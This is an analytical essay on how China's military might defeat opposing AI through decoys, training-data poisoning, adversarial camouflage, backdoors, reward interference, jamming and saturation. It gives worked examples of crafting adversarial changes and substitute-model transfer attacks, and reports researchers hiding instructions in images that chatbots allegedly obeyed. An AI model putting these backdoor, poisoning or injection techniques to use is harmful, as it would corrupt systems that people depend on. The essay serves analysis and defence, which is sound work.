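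The best candidate is a Red-Blue confrontation at Zhurihe, a large PLA training ground in Inner Mongolia. In PLA exercises, Red usually represents the PLA and Blue the enemy. Such confrontations are routine. *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises* (Logan, 2017) describes them as a prominent feature of the large "Stride" series, which completed a round in the summer of 2016.

In Singer and Graham's account, Blue opened fire at night on what it took to be Red's artillery and appeared to destroy wave after wave of targets. Blue then began moving its guns, because an enemy can trace shells back to where they were fired. The exercise controllers stopped the action and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. Red had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of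 units and troops. Blue had wasted its fire and given away its own positions. Giving away its positions may well have been the worse loss, and calculations of the fire wasted on decoys don't include it.

Singer and Graham don't give the date or name the units, which makes the Chinese original hard to trace. They write that the decoys fooled Blue's "sensors and AI-assisted targeting", but that is their wording, not a quote from the Red commander. He may have said something similar, or they may have inferred it from Blue's equipment.

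We cannot safely infer that Blue used AI, although it is plausible, since earlier CSET research, which Bresnick summarizes, found that the PLA was acquiring AI for target recognition. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA's current forces. Experts told Desmarais (2026), reporting for Euronews, much the same, despite China's public displays of autonomous drones and "robot dogs". Even if Blue did use AI, we could not tell from the exercise whether human observers would have done better against the same decoys at night.

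In August 2023, the air force drone regiment held a drill that trained pilots to tell real targets from fake ones. Singer and Graham do not describe a recognition model as part of the drill, which closely resembles the case of the inflatable Scud in Alaska.

Singer and Graham report that PLA air-defence training now gives priority to attackers flying at very low altitude, and that Chinese studies treat low-altitude defence as a problem that combines decoys, deceptive signatures and AI-aided recognition. They do not date the training or name the units involved.

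Low-flying missiles are troublesome because the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 10 metres only within about 31 kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in under two minutes. If a decoy accompanies it, the crew or their software must tell the two apart in that time.

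PLA researchers were working on this combination before AI entered the discussion. In *防空导弹武器试验拖曳式诱饵干扰应用分析* (June 2016), Rong Niantong, of PLA Unit 91851 in Huludao, and Teng Kenan analysed how a decoy towed behind a very low-flying target missile would affect air-defence missiles with different guidance systems. Their purpose was to plan realistic tests of ship defences. The towed decoy emits or repeats signals so that it looks brighter than the missile pulling it. An interceptor that detects both may steer towards the brighter one, or between them, until it is close enough to tell them apart. The study covers radar and infrared guidance and does not mention AI. Recent Chinese studies have apparently added intelligent recognition to this old problem, but that does not show that crews train against an enemy's AI.

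The 2024 study on underwater vehicles, whose authors Singer and Graham do not name, presents a framework to help an unmanned underwater vehicle detect and ignore acoustic decoys while it attacks a surface ship. Such decoys broadcast ship-like noise or return a strong false echo. A system might recognize a decoy because its echo comes from a single point, while the echo from a real 150-metre hull is spread out. The vehicle largely has to make this judgement alone because it has no crew and communications under water are poor. The study is good evidence that Chinese engineers take decoys seriously as a threat to autonomous weapons, but it concerns protecting China's own machines and is not evidence of attacks on anyone else's AI.

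Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on the Chinese military, took a stronger view in the *South China Morning Post* article *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields of the future* (2025). He said that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics", and that the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan to use large numbers of drones in a conflict over Taiwan had been wake-up calls. His account of the motive is believable. The drills that Singer and Graham describe show that the PLA practises deception and detection seriously, but at most one of them pits decoys against an AI.

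### Decoys for sale

Chinese companies sell much of what such deception requires. Singer and Graham list the following products:

- Huaqin Technology sells camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visible light together.
- Yangzhou Spark sells nets, suits, stealth coatings, smoke generators, radar reflectors and devices that simulate a vehicle's signature.
- JX Gauss advertises full-scale inflatable copies of radar vehicles, with moving parts that an operator controls remotely.
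- Chengdu M&S Electronics offers equipment that generates false target signals, and decoy rounds for use against radar.

Multispectral camouflage and decoys with moving parts are responses to better surveillance. Red would need multispectral camouflage against an enemy that fires as soon as any one of its sensors detects a gun. A turning antenna makes an inflatable radar look like a working one in a series of images. Singer and Graham call these "counter-AI products", but the label is broad, since a net that lowers a tank's radar return does so whether a model or a person reads the screen. The products would count as counter-AI in a narrower sense if their makers tested them against recognition models and published the results, but Singer and Graham report no such tests. They also don't say how much of this equipment the PLA has bought.

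### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning works only if several steps all succeed. The attacker must learn what data the enemy collects and what models it intends to train, then get altered examples into that data. The examples must survive any cleaning and labelling and make up enough of the data to change the resulting model. The enemy must then put that model into service and still be using it when the war starts. Retraining on clean data in the meantime would undo the poisoning.

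In another toy example, an army trains a model to sort vehicles by the main frequency of their engine vibration. It has 100 recordings of lorries that average 30 hertz and 100 of tanks that average 50, so training places the dividing line halfway, at 40. Its opponent fits vibrating devices to some lorries and drives them past the army's sensors, which adds 50 recordings at 60 hertz. Analysts correctly label them all as lorries. The lorry average rises to 40, retraining moves the dividing line to 45, and the model now classifies a tank running at 43 hertz as a lorry.

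This sort of poisoning is hard to catch by checking labels because the analysts made no mistake. But the attacker had to supply a fifth of all the data. With 10,000 genuine recordings of lorries, the same 50 false ones would move the line by less than a tenth of a hertz. Real neural networks divide their data in far more complicated ways, and a skilled attacker can exploit this with fewer examples by choosing them to affect a particular target.

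Chinese researchers have shown that such attacks work in the laboratory. Wang, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Type I poisoning attack and its feature analysis*, used a generative network to produce poisoned images whose labels still matched their content. The images caused classification errors in ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV2, three widely used image-recognition networks, and got past the main existing defences. The researchers work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, and present the attack as a security threat that designers of neural networks should study. In such an experiment, researchers can put the poisoned images into the training set themselves, the step a military attacker would find hardest.

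An attacker can attempt that step by staging false behaviour in front of the enemy's sensors, as with the lorries, or by exploiting shared datasets. American intelligence and army officials told Breaking Defense that good training data is so scarce that many organizations use the same sets, and an adversary who knows which one a model learned from has a head start in deceiving it. An insider at a supplier or a labelling company could do more damage with less effort, but would risk arrest.

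The Decoder reports that Georgetown researchers warn militaries might flood social media with false signals, or disrupt commercial satellite-imagery providers, to deceive an opponent's AI tools. This would mostly mislead systems already in use, but it would also poison later models if the opponent saved the material for training. The researchers fear it could cause unintended escalation, because the opponent's system might mistake the false signals for preparations for war.

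*China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study of the PLA's procurement requests, found that the PLA has sought technology to generate and detect deepfakes. CSET links these requests partly to psychological warfare, which targets people. The same technology could produce false images for an enemy's training set, but the requests are not evidence that the PLA intends to use it that way.

Among PLA authors, Kang and Li include corrupted examples in their description of attacks on data, and the 2024 study that Singer and Graham cite lists data pollution and backdoors. Neither text, as Singer and Graham report it, explains how an attacker would reach an American training set. Others have proposed similar attacks against China. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, argues that the United States should use covert action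 to poison the training data of Chinese and Russian systems, so that an enemy drone might misidentify American vehicles. In Taiwan, Chang Chih-wei wants the navy to pollute the data behind the PLA's decision systems.

Singer and Graham write that Chinese forces "are learning" to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's pipeline, but their examples do not support this. Every drill they describe uses physical decoys, false signatures or simulated adversaries, and they name no unit that has practised corrupting training data. On the public evidence, data poisoning in Chinese military writing is still a proposal, though sound laboratory results support it.

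The absence of a known case of data poisoning is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Poisoning works only while the victim is unaware of it, and even the attacker may not know whether it has worked until the enemy's model makes the intended mistake in combat. It is also awkward to rehearse, because a field exercise lasts only days or weeks. The organizers would have to give Blue a model already trained on bad data and see whether Blue noticed.

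## Attacking the algorithm

An attacker who cannot reach an enemy's training data can still look for inputs that the trained model gets wrong. Kang and Li's proposed attacks on algorithms rely largely on this method, and so does the advice of other PLA analysts to probe enemy algorithms and manoeuvre in unexpected ways.

An April 2021 essay in PLA Daily had already predicted that wartime deception would target machines as well as people as weapons learn from data to identify targets, plan and strike on their own. It recalls that before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy. They kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped, so that German officers who counted the raids would expect a landing at Calais. A program that ranked landing sites by the number of raids would always choose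 Calais, whereas a German officer might have become suspicious of such a regular pattern.

### The 2024 list of soft-kill methods

Singer and Graham report that the 2024 study by PLA researchers lists reversal, data pollution, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks as soft-kill methods. They do not name the study or define its terms. Data pollution presumably includes poisoning training data.

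"Reversal" is harder to interpret. If it translates 逆向, the word in the Chinese term for reverse engineering, it probably means working backwards from a model's answers to its parameters or training data. It could also mean swapping labels, so that pictures of tanks are labelled "lorry", but that would be a kind of data pollution and hardly need its own entry.

Several 2024 publications could be the source of the list, but none clearly is. The abstract of Tong and Huang's article on intelligent attack and defence does not contain it. The framework by Chang Heyu and colleagues is closer in subject. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) better fit the description of who wrote the study, since they work at the Army Academy of Artillery and Air Defense and the Academy of Military Science. However, their paper, *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Security Issues*, sorts the weaknesses of AI into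 poisoning, impersonation and sensor failings. Until someone identifies the study, the list is a second-hand report of research and provides little evidence of what the PLA plans to do.

The overview by Wang, Dong and colleagues is at least direct evidence that researchers at PLA institutions know these methods. They write that few AI models are designed with security in mind, and that by exploiting the resulting weaknesses "we can counterattack against artificial intelligence". Most of their examples are civilian, such as face recognition, spam filters and smart speakers, but their category of impersonation has an obvious military use. Impersonation makes a model mistake one thing for another that the attacker has chosen, such as a missile boat for a fishing boat. They explain that neural networks often recognize an object from very few features, so an attacker may only have to change those.

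### How small changes add up

To a model, an image is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Write x for that list and f(x) for the label the model gives it. To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a change δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, ε is the largest size the attacker allows, and the second condition means the label changes.

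A simple example shows why such changes exist. Suppose a model represents an image as 1,000 features, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and labels the image "tank" if the total is above zero. The weights are positive or negative, and their average absolute value is 0.01. One photograph of a tank scores +2.0.

The attacker can change each of the 1,000 features by up to 0.3, which is 3% of the scale. They lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score by only 0.003 on average (0.01 × 0.3), but together the 1,000 changes reduce it by 3.0, from +2.0 to −1.0, and the model no longer classifies the input as a tank.

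Random noise of the same strength would have little effect. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker raises or lowers each feature by 0.3 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. With 100 features instead of 1,000, even the best attack would move the score by only 0.3.

Real neural networks are not linear, but over small changes many are close enough to linear for the same approach to work. A Chinese survey, Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application* (2026), describes adversarial examples as markedly limiting the use of neural networks where safety is critical.

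An army cannot edit the pixels inside an enemy drone, though, so it can only change the vehicle. If 200 of the 1,000 features describe the vehicle and the rest describe the ground around it, a change of 0.3 lowers the score by 0.6, and the model still classifies the vehicle as a tank. To get the score below zero, the attacker would have to change each of those 200 features by more than 1.0, or a tenth of the scale. This is one reason camouflage against AI tends to have bold patterns that people can easily see. Unlike an edited image file, which only has to work once, the pattern also has to work in different light and from different angles and distances.

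### Known and unknown models

The attacker in the toy example knew every weight. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and may not even see its answers. An army that wants to fool a foreign targeting system will usually be in that position.

The usual solution is to build a substitute model, design the attack against it and hope that the attack transfers to the real one. Suppose the substitute has 1,000 weights of the same size as those in the enemy's model, but some have the wrong sign and the attacker doesn't know which. If 900 signs are right, the changes based on the 100 wrong signs cancel out 100 of the right changes. The enemy model's score then falls by 2.4, from +2.0 to −0.4, and the attack succeeds. If only 800 are right, the score falls by 1.8 and the model still classifies the target as a tank. The attack works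 against the substitute in both cases, so the attacker can't tell from their own tests whether it will work against the enemy's model.

Two models trained on similar images are likely to share weaknesses because they will have learned similar features. An attack developed on one model is less likely to work on the enemy's if the enemy's model was trained on different data, uses another kind of sensor or preprocesses its images differently. Wang, Dong and colleagues describe research in which designing an adversarial example against several networks at once helped it fool others, including a commercial system. It is also easier to make a model misidentify an object than to make it choose a particular wrong label. For example, an attacker has more ways to keep a tank from being recognized than to get it classified as an ambulance.

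If a model answers questions from the public, an attacker can make a better substitute by copying it. In distillation, engineers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Distillation is commonly used to make cheaper models, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes PLA-linked researchers who also try to keep the teacher's owner from noticing. According to Cyber Security News' *Chinese Military Researchers Use AI Distillation to Train Drone and Battlefield Systems*, which summarizes the report, PLA-affiliated teams have explored building substitute models for black-box attacks. A paper from the Army Engineering University, where Kang and Li work, proposed using distillation to transfer knowledge of how to break AI safety mechanisms to small tools that could attack continuously.

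Cyber Security News also describes experiments in which military researchers hid written instructions inside images of tanks and warships. The researchers claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude read the hidden text and followed it. Attackers can use this technique, known as prompt injection, without knowing a model's parameters. It only works on models that can read text and act on it, so it would not work on a simple recognition model that sorts shapes into "tank" and "lorry".

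Anyone with an account can query a chatbot, but an attacker has no such access to the recognition model in a military drone, which its owner has strong reasons to keep secret. The attacker might have to capture a drone and extract the model, which would allow a white-box attack until the owner replaced the model.

### A camouflage experiment

Researchers from Zhejiang University and the Academy of Military Science's Defense Innovation Institute have tested an attack of this kind on vehicles. Several gave e-mail addresses at the National University of Defense Technology, another PLA institution. Earlier researchers had mostly put a patch on one flat part of a car, which doesn't work when the camera is on the other side. In *FCA* (2021), Wang, Jiang and colleagues covered the whole painted body with a pattern. They adjusted the pattern on a three-dimensional computer model of a car until YOLO-V3,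 a public object detector whose parameters they knew, often failed to detect the car.

They then tried the pattern on four other public detectors that they had not used to design it. One test used 3,000 images from a driving simulator. For the other, they printed the pattern, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone, from eight directions, at three distances and in three settings. The table shows the share of images in which each detector correctly found the car.

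| Detector | Simulator, plain car | Simulator, camouflaged | Toy car, plain | Toy car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92% | 32% | 100% | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86% | 34% | 89% | 24% |
| SSD | 82% | 29% | 78% | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89% | 31% | 97% | 29% |

The attack transferred. In the simulator, all four detectors missed the camouflaged car about two-thirds of the time. The toy car was a harder test for the attacker because printing and photography alter colours, but three of the detectors did no better there than in the simulator. The fourth, YOLO-V5, was the newest and found the car in 65% of the photographs. When an earlier method was used to cover only parts of the toy car, YOLO-V5 found it every time.

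These results are better than one would expect from Wang, Dong and colleagues, who report that physical attacks succeed much less often than digital ones. They describe an experiment in which small pixel changes were lost when the researchers printed an image and photographed it. The pattern from Wang, Jiang and colleagues probably survived better because it was bold and covered the whole car.

Results from a toy car may not hold for an armoured column. A real vehicle collects mud and dust, and a drone may photograph it through haze from several kilometres away. The researchers chose a car because cameras that detect vehicles are common in daily life, and they did not test a military vehicle. Their tests from different heights stopped at a camera angle of 50 degrees, so they did not cover the view from a drone directly overhead.

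The four detectors were also fairly easy unknown models to attack, because all of them had been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. A military model trained on secret aerial or infrared images would differ much more from the attacker's substitute model. Yang, Li and colleagues, whose camouflage patch is described above, face the same difficulty applying their method to an enemy's model.

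A weakened detector can still find a camouflaged vehicle if it sees enough images. If it detects the vehicle in 30% of images and its mistakes are independent, it has a 97% chance of detecting it at least once in ten images. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a pattern that works from one angle will work again from the same angle. A drone that circles the vehicle gets more varied views. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that the attack's success rate against YOLO-V5 ranged from 69% to 100%, depending on the view, on images with a blank background.

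Using several detectors would help the defender as well. The researchers found that their camouflage failed in 17% to 29% of the training images, depending on the detector. At least one of the four detectors found the car in 41% of the images, but all four found it in almost none. A defender who ran all four and acted on any detection would find more cars than with any single detector, but would also have more false alarms and need more computing power.

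Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested only ordinary camera images. A printed pattern does not reduce a vehicle's engine heat or change the shape that radar measures, so a defender with thermal sensors or radar could still find the vehicle. But several sensors can fail together even when nobody attacks them. Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of a Tesla that hit a white lorry in 2016 while driving itself. By their account, the car's radar misidentified the high side of the lorry as a road sign, and its image recognition misidentified the white trailer as cloud in the strong sunlight.

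The May 2020 essay in PLA Daily also warns that when many AI systems operate on one battlefield, conflicts between their interpretations can make them more fragile. If a camera reports a lorry and a radar reports a tank, the software needs a rule for choosing between them, and an attacker who knows the rule only has to fool the sensor it favours.

Kang and Li's proposal to use crafted inputs has research behind it. In the camouflage experiment, a PLA institute designed a pattern that made unfamiliar detectors miss a car in photographs. The experiment is much weaker evidence that such inputs would defeat an American targeting system in the field, where the attacker would face an unfamiliar model and probably several kinds of sensor.

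### Changing the model with a backdoor

A backdoor avoids the problem of transfer, because the attacker decides in advance how the model will fail. The backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one on ordinary images, but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains the trigger. The *Survey of Textual Backdoor Attack and Defense*, a Chinese review of such attacks on language models, says they became a particular concern as engineers came to rely on pre-trained models. A company that downloads a general model and adapts it for military use may end up with a backdoor that someone else put there.

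Testing is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose the wing marking in the earlier example appears by chance in one image out of 100,000. A test with 10,000 images has about a 10% chance of including even one. If it does, the testers will see a single wrong answer among hundreds of ordinary mistakes.

The attacker has to choose a trigger that its own forces can display in combat and that rarely appears otherwise. If friendly aircraft often carry a similar marking, the model will make its planned mistake in peacetime, and someone may investigate. The trigger must also be visible to the enemy's sensor, so a painted marking would be useless against a model that works from radar.

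Getting the backdoor into the right model is harder than designing it, and further training may weaken it before anyone uses it. Singer and Graham mention that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, runs a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors. They do not report that the PLA has placed a backdoor in a foreign military system.

### Interfering with rewards

Kang and Li's proposal to disrupt rewards applies to AI systems that learn by trial and error to favour the actions that earn the highest scores.

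A reconnaissance drone might keep learning during its patrols and earn one point for each new radar signal it locates. In a valley with real missile launchers, the crews seldom switch on their radars, so the drone earns a point every four hours. The enemy puts cheap transmitters in a second valley and switches one on every half hour. The drone earns points eight times as fast there, so its software sends it there more and more often. Its sensors work perfectly throughout and the signals are real, but its designers rewarded it for finding signals when they wanted it to find launchers.

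This attack works only on a system that keeps learning in the field or that chooses each action by calculating a running score. Engineers often use rewards to train a model and then fix its parameters before it goes into service. Changing the rewards after that has no effect. Even in a vulnerable system, the designers could stop the trick in the valley by giving points only for confirmed launchers. Singer and Graham cite no Chinese experiment with this kind of attack, so it has weaker support than crafted inputs.

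### Learning the rule and breaking the pattern

An attacker can sometimes predict what a model will do without knowing its parameters. The air-defence algorithm in the earlier example always protected the most valuable target, and anyone who watched enough raids could work out that rule. Probing speeds this up because the attacker chooses what the algorithm has to respond to.

For example, a ship's software might treat any approaching object above a certain speed as a missile. The attacker knows only that the limit lies between 100 and 900 metres per second. A test flight at 500 metres per second shows which half of the range contains it, and each further flight can halve the range again. After five flights the attacker knows the limit to within 25 metres per second and can plan an attack with slower drones.

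The rules in a real system are harder to find. The software may also consider height, heading and the strength of the radar echo. The crew can overrule it, and can hold fire or respond late on purpose to mislead the attacker. A public chatbot can be tested with thousands of questions with little effort, but each test of a warship requires a flight and may lead to combat.

PLA writers do see a need for such knowledge. In the May 2025 essays that Morris and colleagues summarize, one author argues that the PLA must know an opponent's intentions and the structure of its reconnaissance and communications systems to defeat its kill chains. Another recommends quantifying the enemy's weaknesses and using models to predict its actions. Neither recommendation, as Morris and colleagues report it, includes a method for probing an algorithm.

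Unexpected manoeuvres require even less knowledge. Suppose a model predicts a column's route from records of past marches, all of which used one of three roads, and gives those roads probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. These add up to 100%, so if the column drives up a dry riverbed instead, it takes a route to which the model assigned no probability.

The attacker needs only a rough idea of the model's training data. American models of PLA behaviour are probably trained on a good deal of data from Chinese exercises, so the PLA has some control over the patterns in that data. But unlike the designer of an adversarial example, an attacker who simply does something unusual cannot choose the model's mistake. The model might send the enemy's drones to the wrong road, or flag the column as an anomaly and draw attention to it.

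Unusual manoeuvres also have practical drawbacks. The riverbed is slower than the road and may damage vehicles. Once the enemy has recorded the move and retrained its model, it will be less of a surprise. Troops tend to carry out unfamiliar manoeuvres badly, and if they rehearse where satellites can see them, the rehearsal may end up in the enemy's training data.

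## Jamming links and exhausting computing power

To deceive a model, an attacker needs to know something about how it works or the data it was trained on. Attacking the equipment around the model takes less knowledge, because no model can give answers without electricity, processors and incoming data. Kang and Li classify this equipment as computing power, the third target in their scheme, and Singer and Graham put communication links in the same category.

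### Strikes on data centres and their power

The effect of a hard kill on a data centre depends on what the centre does. If the centre only trains models, the loss may not show for weeks, until the other side changes its camouflage and nobody can retrain the model. If it runs models for units in the field, those units immediately stop receiving the models' output.

Commanders can protect their computing power by spreading the work across several data centres. Suppose three centres each run at 60% of capacity. If a missile destroys one, the other two can take over its share by running at 90%. If a second missile destroys another, the last can do only 56% of the work. The first strike reduces the defender's spare capacity but not performance, so an attacker who can manage only one strike may do better to choose another target.

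Instead of hitting the servers themselves, an attacker could target their power or cooling. Cutting the mains supply is rarely enough, because batteries usually keep servers running until diesel generators start. The attacker would also have to stop the generators or their fuel deliveries. A cyberattack on the cooling controls could force the servers to shut down before they overheat, but it would need access to the right network, and engineers might restart the system within hours.

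Western analysts use the same three categories. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* examines cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. It also considers "tailored" nuclear weapons, whose electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics, but concludes that military AI does not make their use more likely. It argues that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties. Kang and Li's proposal could therefore have very different consequences depending on which data centres they have in mind. Hitting a lorry full of servers near the front would be an ordinary act of war, while hitting a commercial data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the American mainland. Singer and Graham do not report which kind of data centre Kang and Li mean.

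### What a jammed system can still do

A radio receiver can recover a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency. Suppose a drone's operator and an enemy jammer both transmit with 10 watts, the operator from 10 kilometres away and the jammer from 2 kilometres away. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the jammer's signal reaches the drone 25 times as strong as the operator's and drowns out the commands. If the drone and its operator hop among 50 channels in an order the enemy doesn't know, the jammer has to spread its power over all 50, and on any one channel its signal arrives half as strong as the operator's. A well-designed link can work under those conditions.

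A jammer interferes with receivers, so its effect depends on which receivers are near it. One placed near the target can keep an approaching drone from receiving commands, but an operator far behind the front may still receive the drone's video.

A remotely piloted drone that loses contact with its operator follows a preset instruction, such as to hover, land, fly home or finish a planned route. To fly home, it has to know where it is, which is difficult if the enemy also jams satellite navigation. Inertial sensors, which estimate position from the drone's own movements, can help for a while, but their errors grow over time. To search for a new target and attack it without further orders, the drone needs a recognition model on board.

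A swarm whose members lose contact with each other can no longer divide up the work. Suppose ten drones attack ten missile launchers and each drone destroys whatever it aims at. With working links, they take one launcher each and destroy all ten. Without links, each drone picks a launcher at random, so some drones pick the same one and the swarm destroys six or seven on average. Engineers could assign the launchers before take-off, but then a launcher survives whenever the defenders shoot down the drone assigned to it.

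Even the random choice assumes that every drone can still find all ten launchers. *无人机集群的干扰管理* (2025), a Chinese engineering paper on interference in drone swarms, finds that electromagnetic interference, sensing errors and changes in weather and terrain overlap and together weaken a swarm's communication, sensing and control. The paper considers civilian uses such as mapping and deliveries, but a swarm in combat would face the same combination of problems, and an opponent would make them worse.

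Jamming can also separate a sensor from the computer that interprets its data. Suppose a drone sends 10-megabyte images to a server that looks for tanks. At 10 megabits a second, each image takes 8 seconds to arrive. If jamming cuts the speed to 1 megabit a second, each takes 80 seconds, and a moving tank may be a kilometre away by then. A drone that runs the model itself could send just the word "tank" and a position, which would take less than a thousandth of a second even over the slower link. But the model would have to run on a small processor and might be less accurate.

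The PLA has reason to worry about such attacks on its own forces. Wang and colleagues found four themes in PLA research on kill chains, and two of them, cooperation among several machines and data transmission, usually depend on radio links.

Chinese engineers also propose using AI to keep those links open. *米F35の弱点まで見抜いたか* (Park, 2026), a Japanese-language news report relaying the *South China Morning Post*, describes an April 2026 paper in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The paper argues that AI combined with the physics of radio waves could change frequencies, signal paths and radar settings in real time to escape jamming and tracking. *浅析电磁空间博弈智能化演进* (July 2026), a commentary from China's official military news site, says the electromagnetic contest is rapidly becoming intelligentized and could even decide the outcome of joint operations.

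Park describes a concept but reports no trial results. Unlike random hopping, an AI that always moves to the clearest channel would be predictable to an opponent who can detect the same interference, and the opponent could leave one channel clear and wait there.

### The arithmetic of saturation

In a saturation attack, the data gets through, but there is too much of it to process in time. One way to create extra data is to record a radar's pulse and send back copies at different delays. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return, so each copy looks like another object.

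In this toy example, an air-defence computer can process 100 contacts a second. A contact is anything the sensors report as a possible object. The computer handles all 40 real contacts until the attacker adds 200 false ones. If it then takes contacts at random from the total of 240, it processes 42% of them, including about 17 real ones a second.

The first 60 false contacts only use up spare capacity. After that, each additional one has less effect as the numbers grow. With 400 false contacts, the computer still processes 9 real ones a second, and reducing that to 4 takes 960 false contacts.

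A contact the computer misses in one second may still be there in the next. If every contact stays in view for five seconds and the computer chooses afresh each second, it has a 93% chance of processing a given real contact at least once. However, it may need readings from three successive seconds to work out a missile's course, and its chance of getting all three in any given three seconds is only 7%.

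A computer that queues contacts instead of dropping them will process every one eventually, but too late. In the example, 240 contacts arrive each second and the computer clears 100, so 1,400 are waiting after ten seconds. A contact that arrives then waits 14 seconds, while a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers more than 4 kilometres.

A priority rule is a better defence. Suppose the computer can check a contact's speed with almost no computation, and processes the fast ones first. Thirty-six of the 40 real contacts are fast, but only 30 of the 200 false ones are. The computer processes all 66 fast contacts and uses its remaining capacity on slow ones. It now processes about 37 real contacts a second.

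An attacker who works out this rule can slightly shift the frequency of the copied pulses so that the false contacts appear to move fast. If all 200 do, they crowd out the real ones. The attacker could also leave the false contacts alone and send slow drones, which the computer would put at the back of the queue. Both methods leave the defender worse off than if the computer chose contacts at random.

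| Situation | Real contacts processed each second |
|---|---|
| No false contacts | 40 |
| 200 false contacts, computer chooses at random | 17 |
| 200 false contacts, fast ones first | 37 |
| Fast ones first, all false contacts appear fast | 15 |
| Fast ones first, all real contacts are slow | 13 |

These false contacts can be much cruder than the decoy guns described earlier, because they take up computing time even if the computer rejects them. A decoy gun has to be classified as a real gun to attract a missile.

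The electromagnetic noise in Singer and Graham's account doesn't necessarily give a computer more work. Many radars raise their detection threshold as noise increases, so they miss weak objects but report few false ones. To use up processing time, the attacker has to send signals that resemble targets or messages.

Chinese companies sell equipment that could do this or help units train for it. Singer and Graham list Chengdu M&S Electronics, whose simulators play back hostile radar and communications signals to confuse receivers, and Balu Electronics, whose jamming simulators produce interference against several targets at once. This equipment is also useful in ordinary electronic warfare. Singer and Graham name no exercise in which a PLA unit overloaded an AI system's processors, so there is less evidence for saturation as a counter-AI method than for decoys.

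### Stopping swarms

A more immediate reason for the PLA to attack drones' links and electronics is that it has had trouble stopping drones. In Defense One's *China's counter-UAV efforts reveal more than technological advancement* (2025), Graham and Singer report that countermeasures stopped only about 40% of incoming drones in PLA exercises in the summer of 2024. They do not give the number or type of drones, so the figure is only a rough guide. But Chinese authorities evidently saw a problem, since they issued 205 procurement notices for counter-drone technology in 2024, up from 122 in 2023 and 87 in 2022.

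Chinese commentators recommend defending in layers, with jamming, lasers, microwaves, and guns or missiles all drawing on a shared network of sensors. If three layers each stopped 40% of the drones that reached them, about 22 out of 100 would still get through. More would get through if all three layers relied on the same radar and the attacker saturated it. Researchers at the PLA Naval Research Institute want AI to combine the sensor data and help make decisions against swarms. This would make the defence faster but would also give the attacker another computer to overload.

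Jamming achieves little against autonomous drones of the kind Yang and Gao described in 2021, or against drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. High-power microwaves work against both. A strong pulse produces currents in a drone's wiring that can upset or burn out its circuits. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told The Telegraph in *The race is on to build the next superweapon* (2025) that such a weapon works against fibre-optic drones because it destroys the electronics on board. In Kang and Li's terms, destroying those electronics is a hard kill on computing power at the scale of a single drone.

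China's best-known example is the Hurricane-3000, made by the state-owned company Norinco. Graham and Singer give its range as 3,000 metres, while Asia Times says the truck-mounted weapon can destroy swarms more than 3 kilometres away. Both figures appear to come from Chinese descriptions, not independent tests. The weapon was on display at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, as shown in a picture from Chinese state television that Graham and Singer published before the Beijing parade of September 2025. Asia Times must therefore be wrong to call the parade its first public display.

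A microwave weapon can hit many drones at once, whereas a laser has to burn through them one at a time. But the microwave energy spreads out, so doubling the distance cuts the power reaching a drone to about a quarter. A pulse that destroys circuits at one kilometre might only cause a restart at three. Graham and Singer mention high power consumption as another problem, and report that Chinese engineers are turning to gallium nitride amplifiers to improve efficiency.

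The United States has a similar weapon, which Chinese researchers study closely. *Overview of U.S. Army Counter-UAS IFPC-HPM High-Power Microwave Weapon Development*, by Jiao, Zuo and colleagues at the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an, reports that the weapon has reached its second generation and that the U.S. Army has deployed it experimentally in the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. The paper also describes AI-enabled control that shapes the pulses and limits them to precisely defined zones. Studying the weapon probably helps China both to copy it and to protect its own drones better.

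PLA researchers have drawn broader lessons from Ukraine. Morris and colleagues translate the abstracts of three conference papers whose authors include researchers at the National University of Defense Technology. In one, Li Zhiqiang and his co-authors find that command of drones in the war has become agile, distributed and hard to destroy, and recommend these features as a reference for the PLA. Another paper, from the university's college for electronic countermeasures, urges the PLA to learn from how both sides use drones. These abstracts are evidence that the PLA is studying drones and command under attack, but they do not discuss making an enemy's AI fail.

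### When the link to the operator fails

Decoys and crafted inputs misinform the human officer, while jamming can cut the officer off from the drone entirely. If the link is broken, a drone that needs approval for each shot cannot get it, and an officer who only supervises can no longer stop the drone. Someone therefore has to decide before take-off whether the drone should stop or continue alone when it loses contact.

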